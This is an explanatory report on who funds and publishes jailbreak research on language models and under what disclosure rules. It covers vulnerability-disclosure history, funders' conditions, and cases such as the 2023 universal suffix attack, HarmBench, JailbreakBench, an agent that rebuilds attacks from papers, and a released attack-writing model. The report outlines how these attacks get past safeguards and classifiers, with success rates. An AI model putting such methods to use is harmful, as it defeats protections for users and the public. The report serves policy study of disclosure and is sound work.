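# Who funds and publishes attack research on AI safeguards, and under what rules

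## What attack research is and how software flaws came to be disclosed

Attack research on AI safeguards is the search for ways around the measures meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Researchers work at universities, the companies that build the models, nonprofits and government institutes, and some work alone. They usually aim to get weaknesses fixed. But information that helps a developer fix a weakness can also help someone exploit it, so it matters who funds the work, who learns of the findings and when they become public.

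Developers normally use several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track its use after release, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The filter is often a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Looking for jailbreaks is a form of red teaming, attacking a system with its owner's permission or for research to find its weaknesses. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from the international panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs, noted that training against attacks had improved during the year, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when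 they had ten attempts.

A successful attack gives the researcher several things that differ in how much they help other people. The finding is only the fact that a certain model's safeguards failed on a certain kind of request. The method explains how the attack works. Code automates the method, so people can run it without understanding it. The researcher also has the prompts that worked and the model's answers. A developer needs the prompts to reproduce the failure and test a repair, but a stranger can paste them in unchanged. The answers may contain the information that the safeguard was meant to withhold.

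The researcher then has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much to release. These are old questions in computer security. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to a finder who repeatedly asks what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, had handled such reports for nearly three decades, and its staff concluded that many of the disputes have no single right answer. Sometimes a contract settles these questions beforehand. A company may run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, and may require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids finders from sharing what they found or discussed.

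### From the internet worm to the 90-day deadline

Late in 1988, a self-replicating program spread through many defense and research computers. In response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (now CERT/CC) that December. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, and it also made the team a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. People who found flaws could now report them to someone other than the company at fault. The center still takes reports, including those about AI systems.

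The new arrangement gave no assurance that a report would lead to a repair. In 1993 a mailing list called Bugtraq opened for unrestricted public discussion of security flaws, a practice its supporters called full disclosure. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, set out the argument against quiet reporting, though he was not a neutral observer, having helped found the company that came to run the list. He argued that quiet reporting assumes the honest finder is the first finder, when attackers may have held the same flaw for months or years. Secrets also leak or get rediscovered, and working attacks had repeatedly surfaced between the report and the patch. He also thought that open discussion taught programmers to stop making the same mistakes, and gave the example of one common memory error for which new attacks had fallen from ten a week to very few. Critics replied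 that overworked administrators could not keep up and that publication helped attackers. Rauch conceded that full disclosure put dangerous code into the hands of people who might not handle it responsibly. Bugtraq's own organizers encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting details.

The compromise took shape in 2000. In June a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published rules for dealings between finders and vendors, which the University of Fribourg lists as the first attempt to formalize those dealings. The rules aimed for a joint announcement with a patch and let the finder decide whether to include attack tools. In October, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) told Bugtraq's readers that the center would publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that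 the center would continue to withhold exploits, meaning code that shows how to use a flaw. CERT/CC thus separated the question of when to publish from the question of how much to publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that the staff set a date because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public just to make a vendor act.

Vendors disliked disclosure deadlines. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft general manager Matt Thomlinson replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which had caused much argument, with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Under Microsoft's version, the finder tells the vendor or a go-between about the flaw and withholds the details until the vendor has had the chance to offer a tested fix. Thomlinson argued from ten years of Microsoft's experience that exploitation became significantly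 more likely once details were public. The policy had no provision for cases where the fix never came. Google's researchers had worked on similar terms for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019) described the results as not "particularly compelling". Many fixes had taken more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

Google set up Project Zero in July 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, both its own and other companies'. Evans (2014) promised that the team would report each flaw only to the software's vendor and file it in a database that later became public. Vendors had 90 days before the team published a flaw. When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of another large program, and it added a 14-day grace period for vendors who had already scheduled a patch.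 The term "coordinated disclosure" now generally also covers this kind of arrangement, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The period before publication, when the finder keeps the flaw secret, is called the embargo.

The deadlines seem to have worked. Willis (2020) reports that vendors met the deadline for 97.7% of the team's reports in 2019, whereas around 2014 some fixes took more than six months. These are Google's own figures, and some vendors have admitted prioritizing Project Zero's reports over those without deadlines, which inflates the result. Outside evidence points the same way, however. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, and estimated that disclosure raised the probability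 of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that attack code released before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Project Zero does publish demonstration code, arguing that it usually covers one part of a longer exploit chain and that an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use it. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a working prompt may be usable as it is.

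Under this arrangement, vendors got a private warning and a known number of days to act on it, and users got patches sooner. Finders got credit for the discovery and a publication date that a slow vendor could not keep postponing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a record of having followed the process also showed finders' good faith and helped them avoid legal trouble.

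Project Zero has changed its 90-day rule several times and is now shortening the period. From 2021, if a vendor patched a flaw on time, the team waited a further 30 days so that users could install the patch. Under the *90+30 policy*, for example, a flaw patched on day 47 would be published on day 77. In July 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned, without technical details. Willis (2025) wanted companies that build on the affected product to know that a fix was on its way. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) abolished the extra 30 days on November 13, 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not there is a patch, and the period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team made these changes because attackers with language models find the same flaws sooner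 and can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so secrecy after a patch no longer protects users. Vendors persuaded the team to shorten the period in steps, partly because they worried that a company facing a deadline it cannot meet may stop trying.

### Where language models do not fit the pattern

Researchers who attack language models have borrowed much of this practice, often including the 90-day deadline. It fits imperfectly, partly because it is harder to say what counts as a flaw in a model. The standard definition of a software vulnerability requires a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, but a model that explains something dangerous may be running exactly as built. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope, so whether a behavior is a flaw depends on what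 the developer said about the model. If a developer releases a model with no protections and says so, a jailbreak of it would hardly count as a flaw.

Flaws in models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually correct it and check that the attack no longer works. A model has no single faulty line to correct, so the developer may have to retrain it or change its design. Because a model's answers vary, the fix may only make the attack less likely to succeed, for example once in ten attempts instead of eight. Cattell and colleagues add that a flaw absent from one version can return in the next, and that outsiders often cannot tell which version of an online model they are using. The difference from software is partly one of degree, since software patches can be poor too. Willis complained in 2020 of vendors who fixed the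 reported case but not its cause. Still, the difficulty of repairing models disrupts the usual disclosure timetable. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed may have no clear end, or may end when the developer has blocked little more than the finder's own examples.

One attack may work on the models of several companies. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that similar systems often share a flaw, yet many finders report to a single developer or to none, partly because they do not know what to report, when or to whom. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) cite jailbreaks that carry over between providers as a reason why better reporting channels are urgent. Project Zero tells only the responsible vendor, which suits a product with one owner. The team argues that sharing a secret with more parties leads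 to leaks and slower patches, and those problems would apply to AI companies as well. But telling one AI developer leaves its competitors' users exposed when the method becomes public. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by one standard technique. It had no vendor to notify, because the inventors of the technique had not deployed the systems at risk and nobody had a list of those who had.

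Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall or patch every copy. Old software has a similar problem when users neglect to update, but careful users at least want the patch, while someone who keeps a vulnerable model in order to misuse it does not. An embargo can still give the maker time to improve the next release, and can protect companies that offer the model online, but it does nothing about the copies already on private machines. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition, describes their misuse as harder to prevent and trace.

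Finally, the severity of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do. The same jailbreak might draw from a weak model only what a search engine would supply, and from a strong one competent help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Severity can also increase after publication, if a method that did little harm at first still works on a more capable successor. Software security has no agreed way to account for severity when setting disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC may change its 45-day deadline for especially serious or trivial threats. Silvanovich does not adjust the deadline for severity, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not whether attackers will find it. That reasoning applies to jailbreaks too, but a single deadline is easier to accept when nearly all flaws will have a working patch by the time it expires, and a jailbreak of a highly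 capable model may not have one by then.

Since 2023 finders and AI companies have improvised around these difficulties, with very different results. Five questions allow a comparison between one case and another:

- Who paid for the work? The payer can often set the terms of publication.
- Who heard of it first? It may have been one developer, all the affected ones, a government or the public.
- How long was the wait before publication, and did an agreement, a repair or the finder's own judgment end it?
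- What did the finder release: the finding alone, the method, the code, or the prompts and outputs?
- How did the lab respond? It may have changed its safeguards and tested them again, paid the finder, disputed the result, closed an account or done nothing that outsiders could see.

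## Who pays for attack research

Most of the publicly known money for attack research on language models comes from philanthropies, governments and AI companies. They usually fund it through broader programs on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A grant for "robustness" may pay for finding jailbreaks, building defenses or both, so the totals below include a lot of money for work other than attacks.

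### Philanthropy

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers. The 2025 figure is about 70% of all the giving the bulletin counts for that year. The estimates are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Even so, researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns down have few alternatives of similar size. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025.

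In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on AI safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it listed 21 research areas and starred the ones it most wanted to support. These included new jailbreak techniques, hidden triggers planted in models, and alternatives to the usual ways of training models against attacks. Researchers could ask for salaries, the cost of running models, start-up money for a university laboratory, or support for a new organization.

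Open Philanthropy, however, preferred some kinds of jailbreak research to others. It said it worried more that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them than that people might misuse them. It therefore asked for inputs that lead a model to work competently toward something its developer had tried to prevent, especially inputs that could occur by accident in ordinary use. Applicants might have to explain how their project related to that concern. Researchers studying how criminals get past a filter could still apply, but their projects were harder to justify.

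Coefficient Giving also funds defenses. It awarded $371,000 to Lin Li and Yarin Gal, of a machine learning group at Oxford, for work on models that hostile prompts can manipulate, according to the university's announcement, *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. They are studying a form of training that might make safeguards hold up better against prompts the developer did not foresee.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is a much smaller funder in this field. According to the bulletin, its AI safety funding was $10 million in 2025, spread over 27 grants, and should reach about $20 million in 2026. *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to more than $5 million for larger ones, over one to three years. Its agenda includes attacks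 mainly as a way to test something else. For example, the foundation wanted to know which red-teaming methods give useful information about whether people can keep control of a model stronger than its overseers.

The next large philanthropic funder may have a direct interest in the results. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is about $250 million. That estimate is rougher than most because it is based on announcements about all of the foundation's giving. The subjects the foundation plans to fund include the safety of AI models, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team responsible.

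### Governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and employs its own attack researchers, also gives grants to outsiders. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced as a £5 million program covering AI misuse prevention and other subjects. AISI's *Grants* page lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the problems the fund should address. Universities and nonprofits in any eligible country can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

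A larger British program funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants were up to £1 million, and some included computing time. The government shares the cost with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026. At that time, the government expected a second round. The institute now thinks a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it plans other academic grants.

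Public and private money have also mixed in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, announced $10.9 million for research on safe and resilient AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). Open Philanthropy had recommended a $5 million grant to the program, which the NSF would pass on to researchers. A scientist with one of these awards could truthfully name a government agency as the funder even though part of the money came from a philanthropy. The NSF has since archived the program.

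DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds some work on attacks against language models. It gave $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University to develop ways to measure how robust the models are, according to Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. But its SABER program, which pays for red teaming of AI, excludes language models. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that SABER covers discriminative AI, which classifies images or sensor readings and does not write text.

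DARPA and the National Science Foundation have since designed a larger program, AI Forge, with resistance to attack as one of its three subjects. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities dated June 1, proposed projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 responses came in, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. The first funding cycle has closed, according to *AI Forge Research Forum*, a page run by GovSignals, a contractor that takes applications.

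### Money and access from AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. In October 2023, they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for independent research (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In a second round in December 2025, 11 organizations chosen from over 100 proposals shared more than $5 million (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Several of the projects involve attacks or tests of whether models give dangerous help. For example, the British company Faculty AI is automating red teaming for biological risks, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers.

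At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. The Frontier Model Forum stressed in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that Meridian did so independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the association has managed the fund directly since then. The companies whose models the grantees study therefore now control the organization that handles the money. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

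Companies also give access instead of cash. An attack researcher must send prompts to a model, often many thousands, and developers normally charge for each one. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for using its public models through an API, the connection that lets a program send prompts automatically, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. University researchers and nonprofits can apply, and OpenAI reviews applications four times a year. It has also offered safety researchers early access to unreleased models under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), and it runs a separate cybersecurity grant program.

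The credits are much smaller than any of the grants above. But researchers cannot buy access to unreleased models, so early access may be worth more to them than a large amount of money.

### How testers earn a living

Organizations that specialize in testing models combine grants with commissioned work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, received funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main funders were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Washington research center CSET and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and to support at least 20 research fellows a year. It argues that having a variety of funders protects its independence.

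No AI developer is named among those supporters, but four developers finance the AI Safety Fund. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, write that FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release. They say that developers listen to the findings but dispute how serious they are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A tester with philanthropic funding can turn down a bad contract more easily than a company that depends on contracts, but it still needs the developer's permission to access a model before its release.

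Customers, rather than donors, pay for commercial testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers and governments trade them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's 2025 range would cover one at the low end.

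Computing is a growing expense too, because more capable models can work on longer and harder tasks, and testing them on those tasks takes more processing power. Testers told Axios that they also had less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. A larger grant would pay for more computing, but only the developer can raise that limit or move the release date. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, said these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said.

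Some attack researchers also earn money from bug bounties or prize contests. These pay for successful attacks, while grants and salaries also fund months of work that produce none.

### What an author line reveals

Readers of an attack paper usually learn who backed it from the authors' affiliations and a note thanking funders. Much of the support can come from outside the authors' own institutions, as it did for *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), which presented an automated method that got past classifiers protecting models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

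All six authors give AISI, a government institute, as an affiliation, and two of them, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, also belong to a group at Oxford. The two companies whose models were attacked also contributed. Anthropic supplied the test questions on biological misuse that the researchers used to measure their success against its model. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had worked against the targeted classifiers. The researchers also used accounts that the companies would not ban, whereas an ordinary customer who triggered the classifiers so often would probably have lost access.

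These contributions mattered more than their cash value suggests. The automated prompts for each target cost a few hundred dollars, less than OpenAI's standard research credit, but developing the method took months of skilled work. The scarce resources for this attack were therefore salaries and accounts that stayed open. A funding note that lists only grants would leave out the accounts.

An author line also leaves out an institution's other ties. Anthropic and OpenAI both help finance AISI's Alignment Project, and Gal's Oxford group has the Coefficient Giving grant for building defenses. Neither tie implies that anyone influenced the paper, and the Oxford grant may have had nothing to do with it, but readers would have to find both in other documents to judge the possibility. Affiliations also don't show whether a company saw a draft, asked for changes or set a publication date. For questions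 of disclosure, those facts may matter more than who paid the salaries.

### Conditions attached to the money

The table compares conditions in programs that support attack research or work close to it.

| Support | What the recipient accepts | What the payer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call (Open Philanthropy) | A legal check before payment; a proposal outside the preferred topics has lower priority | Which topics get money |
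| Challenge Fund (AI Security Institute) | Progress reports and regular meetings; payment normally comes after each month's work | The next payment, which depends on reports |
| AI Forge, as proposed (DARPA) | Sharing of intellectual property with the other participants; key staff who are US citizens or permanent residents | The list of research problems |
| AI Safety Fund, first round (Frontier Model Forum) | Research only on models already in use | Which models researchers may study with the money |
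| Research credits (OpenAI) | The company's usage policies; a 12-month limit | Continued access to the models |
| Early access (OpenAI) | Use for safety research only; OpenAI may read prompts and answers | Access to the unreleased model, which OpenAI can end |

Grant conditions mostly take effect before the research begins, when the funder chooses a topic and a team, while conditions on access apply throughout. A university that has already received its grant can finish a study even if the foundation loses interest, but not if the study depends on a closed model and the developer shuts the account. The Challenge Fund pays in arrears, so the institute keeps some control during the research and can stop paying a project that misses its milestones. Small organizations may also find it hard to pay staff for a month before the money comes.

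The usage policies are an awkward condition for attack research because a successful jailbreak produces the kind of answer they exist to prevent. OpenAI's program page says that researchers must still follow them, and offers guidance for safety researchers who receive a warning or have trouble with their access. This is more help than ordinary customers get, but it comes only after the warning or access problem. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms* also restrict the money to the approved project and require applicants to disclose related research they have already done or have under way.

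OpenAI's general policy on publishing research, the *Sharing & publication policy*, is fairly permissive. The company welcomes papers about its API, including papers on weaknesses and safety problems. It asks researchers to report security issues immediately through its disclosure program, and says it may want to act to protect users when a publication concerns security or misuse. The policy sets no embargo comparable to Project Zero's 90 days. Bug bounties are much stricter, and their NDAs can cover every finding.

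Government funding can come with limits on publication too. In its notice about AI Forge, DARPA said it prefers open-source licenses for the results, but it also asked universities whether they could handle classified work and which contract terms, such as publication restrictions, usually delayed their signature. These were questions to prospective applicants, not grant terms, but they suggest that DARPA expects some projects to limit what researchers can publish.

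### Whether funding shapes the research

Funders' influence shows most clearly in the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of topics leaned toward areas its evaluators already knew, and said the list was not meant to show which research mattered most. It also marked a few areas it preferred applicants to avoid. AISI staff help Challenge Fund applicants revise their proposals before the institute decides on them. DARPA drew up the AI Forge problems at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen government AI officials before inviting universities to describe what they could do.

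Companies and agencies know things about real systems that academics do not, so some of this guidance probably improves the research. But it also leaves fewer people to propose studying problems that would embarrass the companies involved, such as how long they take to fix a reported jailbreak. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* also drew on experts from industry, academia and nonprofits, but it lets applicants propose questions that are not on its list.

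It is harder to tell how much the money changes what researchers do. Some applicants surely take work they had already planned and describe it in the funder's preferred terms. The Challenge Fund asks applicants to show that the research would not happen without the grant, but every applicant has a reason to say so. The restriction in the AI Safety Fund's first round probably had a more definite effect. The fund gave grantees no money to examine models before release, when developers could still fix weaknesses before customers encountered them. Testers whom the developers had chosen to admit did that work instead.

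The evidence on the reporting of results is weaker and mixed. Chan's remark shows that at least one experienced tester felt pressure to keep developers content. A tester who depends on the next invitation has a reason to soften a report, whether or not the developer pays for the work. But in 2026, the year OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing AISI's grants, AISI's researchers published a successful attack on both companies' classifiers. They withheld some technical details, citing the risk of helping attackers. Gleave has publicly criticized developers' NDAs and their handling of reports, although his organization takes money from the industry's fund and needs developers' cooperation to test their models.

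Those examples show that company money does not always prevent criticism, but not how often it does, because findings that testers drop or tone down leave no public trace. AISI and FAR.AI are also unusually secure financially, since AISI has a government budget and FAR.AI has several large donors. A small company with two or three developers as customers would be a better test, and it has the most to lose by talking about them. Stronger evidence would come from several testers with different sources of income examining the same model under the same access terms and publishing their results without the developer's approval.

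## A university attack released with its code, 2023

On July 27, 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Most of them worked at Carnegie Mellon University or the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. They had automated the search for jailbreaks, so a computer could produce large numbers of them, where people had previously written them by hand. They developed the attack on open-weight models, and it also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Trying it on ChatGPT seems to have been unplanned. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group had broken Meta's open model, and Wang decided to try ChatGPT while they were discussing the result.

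The authors thanked four US government funders: DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. The Center for AI Safety provided computing for many of the experiments. Two of the military award numbers date from 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the agencies that made those awards had probably not asked for an attack on chatbots. No AI company appears in the acknowledgments.

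### Notice, release and response

The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week, according to Metz (2023), who covered the release for *The New York Times*. The companies had a few days' warning, compared with CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90. Google may have known sooner, because two of the six authors listed on the project's website are from Google DeepMind. But Metz names only the other four, so those two may have joined later.

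The paper's ethics section mentions telling only the organizations that host closed models. It doesn't mention warning Meta or other makers of open-weight models, who could have used the warning when they trained their next release.

The researchers published the method, the code and some of the text strings that had worked. Metz reported that they held back other strings to limit misuse. They chose the examples on their website because the answers seemed relatively harmless. Withholding strings probably did little to prevent misuse, since anyone with suitable hardware could use the public code to generate new ones.

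Zou and colleagues gave several reasons for disclosing the research in full. They argued that any dedicated team could have found the techniques, which were simple and resembled earlier published work. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the researchers expected disclosure to add little harm for the time being. They expected the risk to grow as people gave language models more freedom to act, and they wanted the danger understood before then.

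The first reason is weaker than it looks. The paper itself asks why nobody had managed such a simple attack before, and notes that most existing methods had failed against models trained to refuse. A dedicated team might well have found the attack, but releasing the code also made it available to people without such a team. The second reason was sound in 2023 but would not remain so, as the paper recognized.

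The companies replied without naming a specific fix or a date. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told Metz that the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done." OpenAI said it appreciated the disclosure, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. The companies could block the published strings, and the authors expected them to, but nobody knew how to stop the method as a whole. Researchers had spent nearly a decade on similar attacks against image-recognition systems without solving the problem.

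### Benchmarks and archives

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later page by the same authors on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, says that their paper sparked "a gold rush of research" on jailbreaking and defense. They have an interest in saying so, but much of the later work does build on theirs. Researchers have reused both the attack and AdvBench, the list of harmful requests released with it.

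One early result was *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika and colleagues, a benchmark that lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. It tested 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models. None of the attacks worked on every model, but each model was vulnerable to at least one of them. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, which suggested that training mattered more than size.

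The same researchers used the 2023 attack to build a defense. While training a small open-weight model, they repeatedly ran the attack against it and taught the model to refuse each new string the attack produced. Afterward the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against Meta's Llama 2 13B, one of the most resistant models at the time. The training took 16 hours on eight processors. The defense helped less against other kinds of attack, and the model scored slightly lower than a comparable one on a test of general ability (6.0 against 6.5).

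The experiment used a research model rather than a commercial product, but it gives a good reason for releasing code. The defenders needed new attacks on the changing model at every stage, which a fixed list of old strings could not have supplied.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) went further in *JailbreakBench* and set up a public archive of jailbreak prompts and the models' answers. They complained that many jailbreak papers were impossible to reproduce because the authors had withheld prompts or code, or had tested online models that later changed. Their funders included the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and the Swiss defense procurement agency, and individual authors had support from Google, Amazon and Open Philanthropy.

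Before publishing, Chao and colleagues shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies. They argued that most attack code was already public, that most of the information in the answers was available through search engines, and that developers could train models on the prompts to make them safer. The argument about search engines applied to the models of early 2024 and a limited set of requests, and would not necessarily hold for a stronger model. The last argument was a prediction, but other researchers began using the material within two months, and Google's team used the benchmark's list of requests in its work on Gemini 1.5.

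The archive let researchers replay the same prompts against different defenses. On one open-weight model, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text cut the 2023 attack's success rate from 80% to 3%, but a popular handwritten prompt still worked 90% of the time. Chao and colleagues cautioned that replaying old prompts is the easiest kind of test. An attacker who knows about a defense will adapt to it, so testing it properly requires the means to generate new attacks.

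Companies got a few days' notice of the attack in July 2023. Even a 90-day embargo might not have given them time to install an effective filter like this one before the code came out. Other researchers proposed such filters later that year, but they were probably responding to the published attack and would have started later under an embargo.

The method itself kept working on at least one commercial model. Chao and colleagues generated new strings on an open-weight model and tried them on versions of OpenAI's models released after the paper. The strings worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. The popular handwritten prompt failed every time on both, and the researchers thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was well known. Publicity seems to have led to a quick fix for that one prompt, but the automated method was harder to stop.

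### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

Until recently, researchers who withheld their code could assume that anyone who wanted to use the attack would have to program it from the paper's description. AI agents can now do much of that work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a jailbreak paper, writes a program to carry out the attack, and checks the program against the paper. The researchers worked at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Melbourne, with Chinese government funding. They used commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for the planning, programming and checking.

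The system rebuilt 30 attacks, in an average of 28 minutes each. On average, their success rates were within six percentage points of those in the original papers. The system could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks. For the other eight it had only the paper, and the rebuilt versions succeeded about 86% of the time on average, compared with about 90% in the papers. The researchers who wrote those eight papers may never have meant to keep their code secret, but an agent could also rebuild an attack from a paper whose authors had deliberately withheld code.

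Having the original code still helped when Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The difference was about five percentage points for two of the attacks and almost 49 for the most complicated one, whose paper left many small choices unexplained. Five attacks are too few for a reliable average, but it makes sense that code would matter most when an attack has many parts. More capable programming agents will probably narrow the gap.

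Withholding code therefore protects much less than it used to, at least against simple attacks that the paper describes fully. Many of these attacks consist largely of a prompt template, which the system copies word for word from the paper. Researchers who want to slow down imitators have to leave out the template or other essential details, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with parts of its attack on classifiers. This makes the claim harder for other scientists to check, a problem Chao and colleagues complained about in the field.

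The same development also lets defenders test their models against a new attack within an hour of its publication, even if the paper came without code. Earlier benchmarks relied on engineers to add each attack by hand, which could take weeks or months. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models and found large gaps in otherwise decent defenses. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from zero to 94%. A developer who tested only a few attacks could easily have missed this weakness.

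The system handles only text-based attacks that work without access to a model's internals, so it could not have rebuilt the 2023 attack. But for the attacks it can handle, publishing the paper is now close to publishing a working tool. Warning developers is therefore most useful before the paper appears, because they can no longer count on the weeks an imitator once needed to write the program.

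### What recent papers disclose

Researchers have recently made different choices about what to withhold, and those choices sometimes offer little protection. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 conversations and got past their safeguards in four. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher in New Jersey, withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, citing a responsible disclosure policy. The paper lists nearly everything else as released, including the code and a language model trained to write attacks.

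That model may be more useful to an attacker than the missing prompts. Owiredu-Ashley trained it for safety testing because ordinary models often refuse to write jailbreaks; in early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. Anyone who downloads the attack model can use it to write new prompts without facing those refusals. Some of its training data came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which researchers had shared to test defenses.

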